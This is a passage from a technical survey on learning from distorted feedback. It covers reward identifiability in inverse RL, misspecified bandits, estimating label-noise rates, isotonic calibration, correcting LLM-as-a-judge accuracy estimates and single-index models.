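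Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and let a reward that arrives one step later count for $\gamma$ times as much, with $\gamma < 1$. Even under the Boltzmann model, behaviour leaves two changes to the reward open. In *potential shaping*, one chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state and replaces the reward by

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

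The agent receives $\gamma\Phi$ when it enters a state and loses $\Phi$ when it leaves. In the discounted sum, all these terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every course of action from $s_0$ changes in value by the same amount, so we can't infer $\Phi$ from behaviour. The other change is *redistribution*, which alters the rewards for different next states but keeps their average for each action. An action that leads to either of two states with equal probability has the same value whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5.

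Economists study the same problem as *dynamic discrete choice*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity when rewards depend only on the state and action and the learner knows the transition probabilities and the discount. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an example of this ambiguity. If an agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}+\gamma\,\times\,\text{future value}}$, then the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ fits any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. With this reward, the future value is $\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = \log 1 = 0$, so the agent chooses each action with probability $e^{\log\pi} = \pi$. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who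 wants only to do what they already do.

Economists usually add a further assumption to single out one reward, for example by fixing the reward of one action in every state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the assumption is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give wrong rewards and wrong predictions of how people would respond to a change. Some predictions are the same whichever reward one picks, so a wrong assumption does not affect them.

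If $\beta$ is also unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be determined either. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) makes this point about players in a game. Their behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to noise, so a player with large rewards and a lot of noise can behave exactly like one with small rewards and little noise.

Skalse and colleagues carry out the same analysis for other kinds of data. In the table, an episode is everything that happens from a starting state onwards, and the noisy comparisons follow a Boltzmann model with known $\beta$. The table leaves out rewards for events that can't happen, which none of these data determine. It also leaves out rewards for possible events that the agent can't reach from any starting state, which comparisons of parts of episodes can reveal but data on whole episodes can't.

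| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Total reward of each episode | Shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of episodes | At least the scale; in some environments, any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
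| Noiseless choices between lotteries over episodes | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state, and the scale |
| Actions of a Boltzmann chooser | Any shaping, and redistribution |
| Actions of a perfect chooser | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Surprisingly, noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of preferring the second of two episodes with total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$ is

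$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}} .$$

Under the Boltzmann model, if people prefer the second option 73% of the time, then $G_2 - G_1$ is about $1/\beta$, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, the difference is about $3/\beta$. A person who never makes mistakes would prefer it 100% of the time in both cases, so we couldn't infer the size of the difference from their choices. But inferring it from noisy choices depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and real people are unlikely to follow the Boltzmann model exactly.

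### When the ambiguity matters

A learner often doesn't need the exact reward. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the data are sufficient if all the rewards that fit them lead to the same result in the intended use. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) similarly calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited data are enough to find a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also looks for a reward that approximately preserves how the players behave.

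By this test, most of the data in the table are enough to find the best behaviour in the environment where the learner collected them. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only an order, which doesn't settle a choice between gambles.

The remaining ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations of trying a door that is open half the time. Rewards of 1 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed fit the demonstrations as well as 0 and 1, or 100 and −99, because each pair averages 0.5. If somebody then repairs the door so that it always opens, trying it is worth 1, 0 or 100, depending on which pair the robot learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that this redistribution of reward between next states leaves an action's average reward completely undetermined wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The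 problem disappears if the reward is known not to depend on the next state.

Combining two kinds of data helps if each rules out some rewards that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so collecting data in several environments may be more useful. If the door is open 50% of the time in one building and 80% in another, the average rewards give two equations for the two unknowns.

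### Information that narrows the possibilities

Reference values, meaning true rewards for a few of the readings, would let the film service distinguish a true share of 0.6 from one of 0.4. Shared structure, such as a single distortion for all options or a single formula that predicts reward from an option's features, lets the learner use the readings of one option to learn about the others. Overlapping raters help because when two people score the same film, any systematic difference between their scores must come from how they use the scale. The learner can also use known outcomes to infer the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a serving player who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the learner can use the player's choices to infer what they believe about their chances.

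## Estimating a partly known distortion, and the cost of getting it wrong

A learner can use reference values, repeated ratings or a suitable assumption to form an estimate $\hat g_a$ of each option's distortion. The estimate is never exact, and a learner that uses it to correct its feedback makes the same error in every round.

### How an error in the assumed distortion spreads

Suppose the learner uses one of the methods for known distortions, with $\hat g_a$ in place of $g_a$. Its average feedback from option $a$ approaches $\lambda_a$, so the corrected value approaches

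$$\nu_a = \hat g_a^{-1}(\lambda_a)$$

instead of $\mu_a$. The argument for upper confidence bounds still works with $\nu_a$ in place of $\mu_a$, so the learner settles on the option with the highest $\nu_a$. Let $e_a = \nu_a - \mu_a$ be the *inversion error*, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap. If every inversion error is smaller than $\Delta/2$, the learner settles on the best option (option 1), because for every other option

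$$\nu_1 > \mu_1 - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} \ge \mu_a + \tfrac{\Delta}{2} > \nu_a .$$

With larger errors it may settle on an inferior option, and its regret then grows linearly.

For example, true error rates of $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$ turn a mean reward of 0.7 into mean feedback of $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.52$. A learner that assumes rates of 0.05 and 0.2 corrects this to $(0.52 - 0.05)/0.75 \approx 0.627$. If a second option has a mean reward of 0.65 and gives undistorted feedback, the learner chooses it and loses 0.05 per round, or about 5,000 over 100,000 rounds. The inversion error of 0.073 exceeds half the gap between the options, which is 0.025.

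For yes-or-no feedback the error has a simple form. If the assumed rates are too low by $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, and $\hat c$ is the assumed slope, then

$$e_a = \frac{\delta_0(1-\mu_a) - \delta_1\,\mu_a}{\hat c} .$$

The two mistakes partly offset each other, since underestimating false positives makes an option look better and underestimating false negatives makes it look worse. The slope in the denominator matters more. If a service assumes a flip rate of 35% for film A instead of the true 40%, it corrects A's 0.58 to 0.77 instead of 0.9 and wrongly ranks A below B, whose value is 0.8. Underestimating B's 10% flip rate by the same five percentage points changes B's value only from 0.8 to 0.77. Cai and colleagues note that their backward correction for verifiers is also unbiased only if the assumed rates equal the true ones.

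The half-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary. Errors that raise or lower every option equally cancel in the comparison. If all options share one increasing distortion and the learner assumes any other increasing distortion for all of them, the order of the $\nu_a$ is still correct, however large the errors are.

### What is proved about misspecified bandits

Bandit researchers call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters fits the true rewards. In most of their work the learner observes undistorted rewards but assumes a wrong formula for how they depend on each option's features. With $d$ features, $N$ options and $T$ rounds, a correct linear formula lowers the worst-case regret from order $\sqrt{NT}$ to order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, which is a large improvement when there are many more options than features.

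Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove that any learner that achieves $d\sqrt T$ regret on every exactly linear problem has linear regret on some problem where a single option departs from the linear formula. Their proof starts with about $\sqrt T$ options that fit the formula. To keep its regret low, the learner can play inferior options only about $\sqrt T$ times in total, so at least one of them gets only a few plays. Raising that option's reward until it is the best barely changes what the learner observes, so the learner still rarely plays it.

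Their own algorithm first tests the formula by playing $d+1$ options and predicting the reward of the last from the other $d$. If the prediction is too far off, it falls back on ordinary upper confidence bounds. This works when most options depart from the formula, but the test can't detect when only one does. A learner with distorted feedback doesn't have this fallback, because if it ignores the model, its feedback may rank the options wrongly.

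Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, cover a case that is closer to distorted feedback. In one version of their problem, the latent reward is a smooth function of the option's features, and the feedback differs from it by a fixed, unknown amount of at most $\varepsilon$ at each option. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every option, including those the learner hasn't tried. If the learner knows $\varepsilon$, it widens its confidence intervals in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt t$ times that standard deviation. Its regret then consists of the usual terms of order $\sqrt T$ plus one of order

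$$\varepsilon\, T\sqrt{\gamma_T},$$

where $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ observations can reveal about the function. For linear functions of $d$ features it grows only like $d\log T$. Bogunovic and Krause also show that regret of order $\varepsilon T$ is unavoidable in general.

A second algorithm achieves the same rate without knowing $\varepsilon$. It works in phases that double in length. In each phase it plays the options with the most uncertain estimates, then discards those that look clearly inferior. It may discard the best option, but a nearly optimal one provably always survives.

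A bound on the largest error allows the same error for every option, although an error matters less for an option that is far from the best. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) therefore allow an error of up to a fraction $r < 1$ of each option's gap, the amount by which it falls short of the best option. If $r = 0.3$, the formula can be off by 0.15 for an option with a gap of 0.5, but it has to be exact for the best option, whose gap is zero. The formula can't rank an inferior option first, since that would take an error equal to the option's whole gap. Liu and colleagues show that a standard algorithm, LinUCB, has regret of order $\sqrt T$ if $r$ is at most of order $1/(d\sqrt{\log T})$, and that an algorithm which eliminates options in phases tolerates $r$ of order $1/\sqrt d$.

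Even errors larger than the gap can be harmless. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two options worth 20 and 18. The learner's model assumes they are worth $3\theta$ and $\theta$ for some number $\theta$. The best fit is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2. But any average of the data gives a positive $\theta$, so the learner always ranks the first option higher. For $d$ features, their condition is that fitting the model exactly to any $d$ options with linearly independent features always ranks the truly best option first. LinUCB's regret is then of order $\sqrt T$.

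Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Single Index Bandits* that existing methods can have linear regret if the assumed curve linking a linear score to the average reward is even slightly wrong.

### Learning error rates without clean labels

Sometimes the noisy labels alone are enough to estimate the error rates. The probability that an item's noisy label is positive is $\tilde\eta(x) = \rho_0 + c\,\eta(x)$, with $c = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1 > 0$. Since $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, $\tilde\eta$ lies between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_1$. An email that is certainly not spam has $\tilde\eta = \rho_0$, and one that is certainly spam has $\tilde\eta = 1-\rho_1$. Researchers call such items *anchor points*.

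*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) estimates $\tilde\eta$ from the noisy labels, then takes its lowest value as the estimate of $\rho_0$ and one minus its highest value as the estimate of $\rho_1$. If the data contain no anchor points, both estimates are too high. With true rates of 0.1 and 0.3, and $\eta$ ranging only from 0.05 to 0.9, $\tilde\eta$ ranges from 0.13 to 0.64, so the estimates are 0.13 and 0.36.

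Sampling error has the opposite effect and makes the minimum too low. If 1,000 emails all have $\tilde\eta = 0.1$ and the learner estimates each value with an independent error of standard deviation 0.02, the lowest estimate will be around 0.035. A low percentile is therefore safer than the minimum. The method also needs a good estimate of $\tilde\eta$, and Liu and Tao found that fitting a standard probabilistic classifier did not work well for this.

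The same estimate of $\tilde\eta$ gives them a way to train on the data. They multiply the loss on each positive label by

$$\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \rho_0}{c\,\tilde\eta(x)} = \frac{\eta(x)}{\tilde\eta(x)},$$

and use the corresponding ratio for negative labels. These weights are never negative, so any convex loss stays convex, unlike under Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased correction.

Anchor points probably explain why the accuracy of forward correction on handwritten digits fell from 97% to 65% when Patrini and colleagues estimated the transition matrix. For each label, they took the image that a network trained on the noisy labels was most likely to give that label, and assumed that the image belonged to that class. They had relabelled 60% of 2s as 7s and 60% of 7s as 1s. A 2 therefore has the label "7" with probability 0.6 and a real 7 has it with probability 0.4, so the anchor point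 for 7 is a picture of a 2. The anchor points for 5 and 6 are swapped for the same reason. A network that fits the resulting matrix perfectly would get all the 5s, 6s and 7s wrong and could only guess between 2 and 7 for the 2s, so it would misclassify about 35% of the digits. Anchor points work only if each label is most common among items that truly belong to its class.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, need a slightly weaker assumption. One of their examples is a detector that has to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Physicists can't produce a pure sample of neutrons to train it on, because fission releases both, and up to about half of the pulses from a fission source may be gamma rays. As in the AUC formula, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the shares of positive and negative labels that are wrong. If $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the feature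 distributions of the true classes, the labelled classes have the distributions

$$\tilde P_1 = (1-\alpha)P_1 + \alpha P_0, \qquad \tilde P_0 = (1-\beta)P_0 + \beta P_1 .$$

They assume that $\alpha + \beta < 1$ and that the true classes are *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither is a mixture of the other and something else. Two normal distributions with different means and the same variance qualify. No item belongs to either class with certainty, but $\eta$ approaches 0 in one tail and 1 in the other.

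The learner can then find the largest share $\kappa_1$ of $\tilde P_0$ that fits inside $\tilde P_1$, and the largest share $\kappa_0$ of $\tilde P_1$ that fits inside $\tilde P_0$. Under these assumptions

$$\kappa_1 = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}, \qquad \kappa_0 = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha},$$

which are two equations for the two unknowns. If $\kappa_1 = 1/6$ and $\kappa_0 = 2/7$, then $\alpha = 0.125$ and $\beta = 0.25$. With 40% positive labels, Bayes' rule turns these into $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$. If the true classes are not mutually irreducible, the method returns the noisiest explanation that fits the data. It attributes as much of the overlap between the classes as possible to wrong labels.

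Repeated labels require no assumption about the features. If two annotators each flip labels at a rate $\sigma < \tfrac12$, independently of one another, they disagree on a share $2\sigma(1-\sigma)$ of items. A disagreement rate of 32% therefore means $\sigma = 0.2$. With unequal rates the learner needs three labels per item, because it also has to find the share $\pi$ of true positives. Let $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ be the labels of one item and $p = \rho_0 + c\pi$ the share of positive labels. Then

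$$E[(L_1-p)(L_2-p)] = c^2\pi(1-\pi),$$
$$E[(L_1-p)(L_2-p)(L_3-p)] = c^3\pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi).$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.28, the first average is 0.0756 and the second is 0.0181, then the only solution with $c > 0$ is $\pi = 0.3$, $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.3$.

These equations hold only if the errors on an item are independent given its true class. When annotators all make mistakes on the same hard items, they agree more often than the equations predict, so the estimated error rates are too low. In the extreme case, a rule-based verifier always repeats its verdict, so running it a second time adds no information. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem with an appeals procedure that sent rejected answers to a different verifier.

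A learner can also choose a loss that doesn't depend on the error rates. *Peer loss* takes the ordinary loss on an item and subtracts the loss from comparing the prediction for a second random item with the label of a third. If predictions $f$ are 0 or 1 and every mistake counts as 1, its average is

$$-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\tilde y) = -2c\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y).$$

The noise only multiplies $\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)$ by $c$, so the same classifier is best on noisy and clean labels. This covariance equals $\pi(1-\pi)$ times one minus twice the balanced error, so peer loss is another way to minimise the balanced error. Menon and colleagues had already shown that this can be done without knowing the labels' error rates.

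### Calibrating against trusted readings

A trusted sample lets the learner measure the distortion directly. Suppose an engineer exposes a sensor to the known levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and gets the readings in the first row of the table. The engineer knows that the response never decreases, so the drop from 0.50 to 0.39 must be noise.

*Isotonic regression* finds the never-decreasing sequence with the smallest total squared distance from the readings. The usual algorithm goes through the readings from left to right. When a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the value to its left, the algorithm merges that value into the average too.

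| Level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| After the first merge | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.70 |
| After the second merge | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

According to the fitted curve, a later average reading of 0.58 comes from a level between 0.7 and 0.9. Linear interpolation gives about 0.80, but monotonicity alone doesn't justify anything more precise than the range. A reading of 0.45 could come from any level between 0.3 and 0.7, where the curve is flat. The flat stretch may be real or may result from having so few readings, and only more reference readings can show which.

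With $n$ reference readings spread evenly over the scale, the error of the fitted curve typically shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. Suppose the fit averages the readings in a window of width $w$. The noise in that average is of order $1/\sqrt{nw}$, and the curve rises by order $w$ across the window. The two balance when $w$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many readings. If the engineer can assume a straight line, or another curve with a few parameters, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ and halving it takes four times as many readings. In either case, the inversion error is this error divided by the slope of the curve.

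For yes-or-no feedback, the trusted sample consists of $m_0$ items that are truly 0 and $m_1$ that are truly 1. The formula for $e_a$ gives the standard error of the corrected mean that results from estimating the rates:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sqrt{(1-\mu)^2\,\frac{\rho_0(1-\rho_0)}{m_0} + \mu^2\,\frac{\rho_1(1-\rho_1)}{m_1}} .$$

For the option with a mean of 0.7 and rates of 0.1 and 0.3, 100 trusted items of each kind give a standard error of 0.056, which is larger than the 0.05 gap between this option and the undistorted one. The learner needs almost 2,000 trusted items of each kind to bring two standard errors below half the gap. Collecting more ordinary feedback doesn't reduce this number.

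Sensors also drift, so old reference readings become misleading. Suppose the response shifts by $v$ per day, the engineer takes $k$ reference readings a day with noise of standard deviation $s$, and the calibration uses the average of the last $w$ days. That average lags behind the current response by about $vw/2$ and has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{kw}$. The mean squared error is smallest when

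$$w^3 = \frac{2s^2}{k\,v^2} .$$

With four readings a day, noise of 0.1 and a drift of 0.001 per day, the best averaging window is about 17 days, which gives a typical error of 0.015. Averaging over a year would make the estimate lag the true value by 0.18.

### Correcting the accuracy that a language-model judge reports

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by asking another language model to mark its answers. If the judge's error rates are $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, the share of answers it marks correct is $\lambda = \rho_0 + c\mu$, where $\mu$ is the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen solved the same equation in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Medical statisticians speak of the test's *sensitivity*, $1-\rho_1$, and its *specificity*, $1-\rho_0$. The *Rogan–Gladen estimate* is

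$$\hat\mu = \frac{\hat\lambda + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{\hat\lambda-\hat\rho_0}{1-\hat\rho_0-\hat\rho_1} .$$

The denominator, which is the slope $c$, is also known as *Youden's J*.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the two rates from a calibration set that people have also marked. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, their 95% interval is

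$$\hat\mu \pm \frac{1.96}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n} + (1-\mu)^2\,\frac{\rho_0(1-\rho_0)}{m_0} + \mu^2\,\frac{\rho_1(1-\rho_1)}{m_1}} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has marked. The last two terms are the uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones, and marks 600 out of 1,000 answers correct. The raw accuracy is 60%, with an interval from 57% to 63%. The corrected estimate is $(0.6-0.3)/0.6 = 50\%$. If the error rates were estimated from 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the corrected interval runs from 40% to 60%, and judging unlimited further answers would narrow it only to 41% to 59%. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with these sample sizes. For most true accuracies, the raw interval almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval did so about 95% of the time.

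A test on real data used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random tenth of the votes served as the calibration set. Correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of repetitions, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

With intervals that wide, the human labels might be more useful on their own. In the example above, people could mark 200 randomly chosen answers and report the result directly, with a margin of 7 points instead of 10. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge helps. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers and marks an unlimited number of them, its accuracy has to be at least 85%. At 90%, it helps only if the model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None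 of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Low rates are especially hard to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. It estimates the judge's sensitivity at 61/70 and its specificity at 91/94. If the judge called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. But the false positive rate is estimated from only three mistakes in 94 pairs. If it were really 1%, the corrected rate would be 4.6%, and if it were 5%, the corrected rate would be zero. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty by drawing a new sensitivity and specificity, as well as a new sample of papers, in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions.

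### When one calibration serves two models

A judge's errors may depend on which model's answers it marks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table shows estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals, based on marks from a third model, Mistral Large.

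| Estimate | Mathematics (truth +0.003) | Biology (truth +0.048) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) |
| PPI++ | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |

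In biology, correcting both models with the same error rates gave a much worse result than no correction, and the interval excluded the true value. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. As with the two films, each option had its own distortion, and dividing by a small slope magnified the error from treating them alike. With separate error rates, the interval no longer overstated the certainty of the result, but Gemma's J was so close to zero that the interval was too wide to be useful.

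*PPI++* uses the human marks differently. It starts from the accuracy $\bar Y$ that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by how much more often the judge approves of the remaining answers:

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y + w\,(\hat\lambda_{\text{rest}} - \hat\lambda_{\text{calibration}}) .$$

The weight $w$ minimises the variance of the estimate and shrinks to zero as the judge becomes useless, which leaves the developer with an estimate based on the human marks alone. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no marks. In biology, PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still missed the true value.

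PPI++ requires human marks for each model's own answers, and the calibration set has to resemble the answers being judged. Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ becomes biased if the share of correct answers differs between the two sets. The Rogan–Gladen estimate does not become biased in this case, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the share of correct answers is more likely to change than the judge's error rates.

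Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, along with the difference in J and its interval. If the interval excludes zero, that is a reason not to share error rates between models, but failing to exclude zero is not enough to justify sharing them. In mathematics, for example, the interval ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction found a clear difference between two nearly equal models. If the judge changes, the developer can run the new judge on the old calibration answers without collecting new human marks.

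### Guarantees from bounds alone

Sometimes the learner can't estimate the distortion but can bound it. If every inversion error is at most $\varepsilon$, choosing the option with the highest corrected value loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per round, because the corrected values of the chosen option and the best option can each be off by $\varepsilon$. In general, no learner can guarantee a loss below $\varepsilon$ per round. If two options have the same corrected value, either could be better by $2\varepsilon$ and the feedback would be the same, so any learner loses at least $\varepsilon$ per round on average in one of the two cases.

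Ranges for the error rates give a range for each reward. The corrected value $(\lambda-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$ falls as $\rho_0$ rises and rises with $\rho_1$. It is therefore lowest at the highest possible $\rho_0$ and the lowest possible $\rho_1$, and highest at the opposite ends. For the option with mean feedback of 0.52, suppose the learner knows only that $\rho_0$ is between 0.05 and 0.15 and $\rho_1$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then

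$$\frac{0.52-0.15}{1-0.15-0.2} \approx 0.57 \;\le\; \mu \;\le\; \frac{0.52-0.05}{1-0.05-0.4} \approx 0.85 .$$

The learner can safely prefer the distorted option to an undistorted one worth 0.5, and can safely reject it in favour of one worth 0.9. It can't tell whether the distorted option is better than the undistorted one worth 0.65. Always choosing the distorted option loses at most 0.08 per round, while always choosing the undistorted one loses up to 0.20, so a cautious learner takes the distorted one. It can limit its expected loss to 0.058 per round by choosing at random each time, with a 72% probability of taking the distorted option. No learner can guarantee a smaller loss over many rounds, because the feedback has the same distribution at both ends of the distorted option's range of possible values.

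If all the options share one increasing distortion $g$, the order of their mean rewards is already certain, and bounds on the slope of $g$ give bounds on the differences between those rewards. With a slope between 0.5 and 1, a difference of 0.1 in mean feedback corresponds to a difference of between 0.1 and 0.2 in mean reward. The learner can then bound its own regret.

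## An unknown monotone function of a linear score

A service with thousands of films can't show each one often enough to measure it separately. It can instead describe every film by $d$ numbers, its *features*, such as its length or how much of it is comedy, and use the reports on some films to predict how people will like others. The simplest formula gives each feature a weight. A film with features $x$ then has the latent reward

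$$x\cdot\theta = x_1\theta_1 + \dots + x_d\theta_d ,$$

a *linear score*, and its mean feedback is $f(x\cdot\theta)$. The function $f$ is the distortion $g$ under the name that this literature gives it, and all films share it. If $f$ is increasing, the film with the highest mean feedback is also the best film. But the learner has to find it among films it has never shown, and for that it needs the weights $\theta$.

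### When the learner knows the curve

If the learner knows $f$, the problem is a *generalised linear bandit*. The usual choice for yes-or-no reports $y$ is the logistic curve $f(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The learner picks the weights $\hat\theta$ that solve

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - f(x_i\cdot\hat\theta)\bigr)\,x_i = 0 ,$$

so that its prediction errors are unrelated to any feature. It then shows the film with the highest upper confidence bound. Kang and colleagues credit Filippi and others with the first such algorithm, in 2010, whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, however many films there are. This literature counts regret in mean feedback, $f(x_*\cdot\theta) - f(x_t\cdot\theta)$, where $x_*$ is the best film on offer and $x_t$ the one shown. The rates below do the same, and the difference from latent regret comes at the end.

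The slope of $f$ matters here as it did for a single option. Near the true weights, a change in $\hat\theta$ changes each prediction in proportion to the slope at that film's score. If the slope is never below $\kappa$, the error in the estimated weights can be up to $1/\kappa$ times as large as with undistorted scores and the same noise. Converting this error back into mean feedback multiplies it by at most the highest slope, $L$. A simple analysis gives a regret bound with a factor of $L/\kappa$. For the logistic curve and scores between −5 and 5, this factor is $0.25/0.0066 \approx 38$. It is larger than necessary for yes-or-no reports, because they also vary less where the curve is flat.

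### What the feedback determines without the curve

Statisticians call this a *single-index model* when $f$ is unknown. Doubling every weight and stretching the curve of $f$ to twice its width leaves all the feedback unchanged, so the learner can find $\theta$ only up to scale. Kang and colleagues fix the scale by making the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The choice of scale doesn't matter when $f$ is increasing, because the same film has the highest score on every positive scale.

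The linear formula still lets the learner recover more than the order of the films. Without it, any increasing function $h$ of the latent rewards would fit the feedback equally well. The formula rules out most of these replacements, because $h(x\cdot\theta)$ is generally not a weighted sum of the features unless $h$ is a straight line. When features vary continuously and $f$ is strictly increasing, the films with a given mean feedback lie on a flat surface perpendicular to $\theta$, which fixes the direction of $\theta$. The learner can then tell, for example, that film A's latent reward exceeds B's by twice as much as B's exceeds C's.

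That conclusion depends on the assumption that the latent reward is linear in the features. The feedback can show that viewers' real enjoyment depends on one weighted sum of the features, but not whether it equals that sum or its cube.

### Alternating between the curve and the weights

One way to learn without knowing $f$ is to improve the curve and the weights in turn. Kalai and Sastry's *Isotron*, from 2009, was the first provably efficient method of this kind, according to Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*. It starts with all weights $w$ at zero and repeats three steps:

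1. Compute the score $w\cdot x_i$ of each of the $m$ examples.
2. Fit a never-decreasing curve $u$ to the responses as a function of the scores, by isotonic regression.
3. Add $\frac1m\sum_i \bigl(y_i - u(w\cdot x_i)\bigr)x_i$ to $w$.

On the first pass all scores are zero, so the fitted curve is the average response $\bar y$. The new weights are then $\frac1m\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,x_i$, the covariance of the response with each feature. This is a sensible first guess, but it gives weight to a feature that is merely correlated with an important one. Later passes correct this, because once the important feature explains the responses, the remaining errors are no longer correlated with the other feature.

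The original guarantee required new data on every pass. Kakade and colleagues remove this requirement in *L-Isotron*, which also limits the slope of the fitted curve to 1. They show that each pass reduces the squared distance between the fitted and true weights by at least the current prediction error minus an allowance for noise. The distance can't fall below zero, so the prediction error must soon become small. After enough passes, the mean squared error above the unavoidable noise is of order $(d/m)^{1/3}$, up to logarithms, and a second bound of order $m^{-1/4}$ doesn't depend on $d$. With a known curve, the same update without the fitting step reaches $m^{-1/2}$.

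An artificial test shows why the slope limit helps. Kakade and colleagues generated 600 examples, each with 400 features and a yes-or-no response. Only the first feature mattered. It took the values −1, 0 and 1, for which the mean responses were 0, 0.5 and 1. Where the mean was 0.5, Isotron used the irrelevant features to separate the 0s from the 1s and fitted a curve steep enough to match them. Isotron's squared error was 0.53 times the variance of the responses, compared with 0.34 for L-Isotron. Chance accounts for 0.33 in this design, so L-Isotron's error was close to the best possible.

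The advantage disappeared on five real data sets, where L-Isotron and linear regression did about equally well. L-Isotron predicted concrete strength better (0.35 against 0.39) and wine quality worse (0.78 against 0.73).

These guarantees hold for examples drawn from a fixed distribution, and they bound only the average error. A bandit learner chooses its own examples, and a small average error helps it little if the errors are concentrated on the best films.

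### Stein's identity

A second method finds the weights without fitting a curve at all. Suppose the features have a known probability density $p$, and define

$$S(x) = -\nabla\log p(x) = -\frac{\nabla p(x)}{p(x)} .$$

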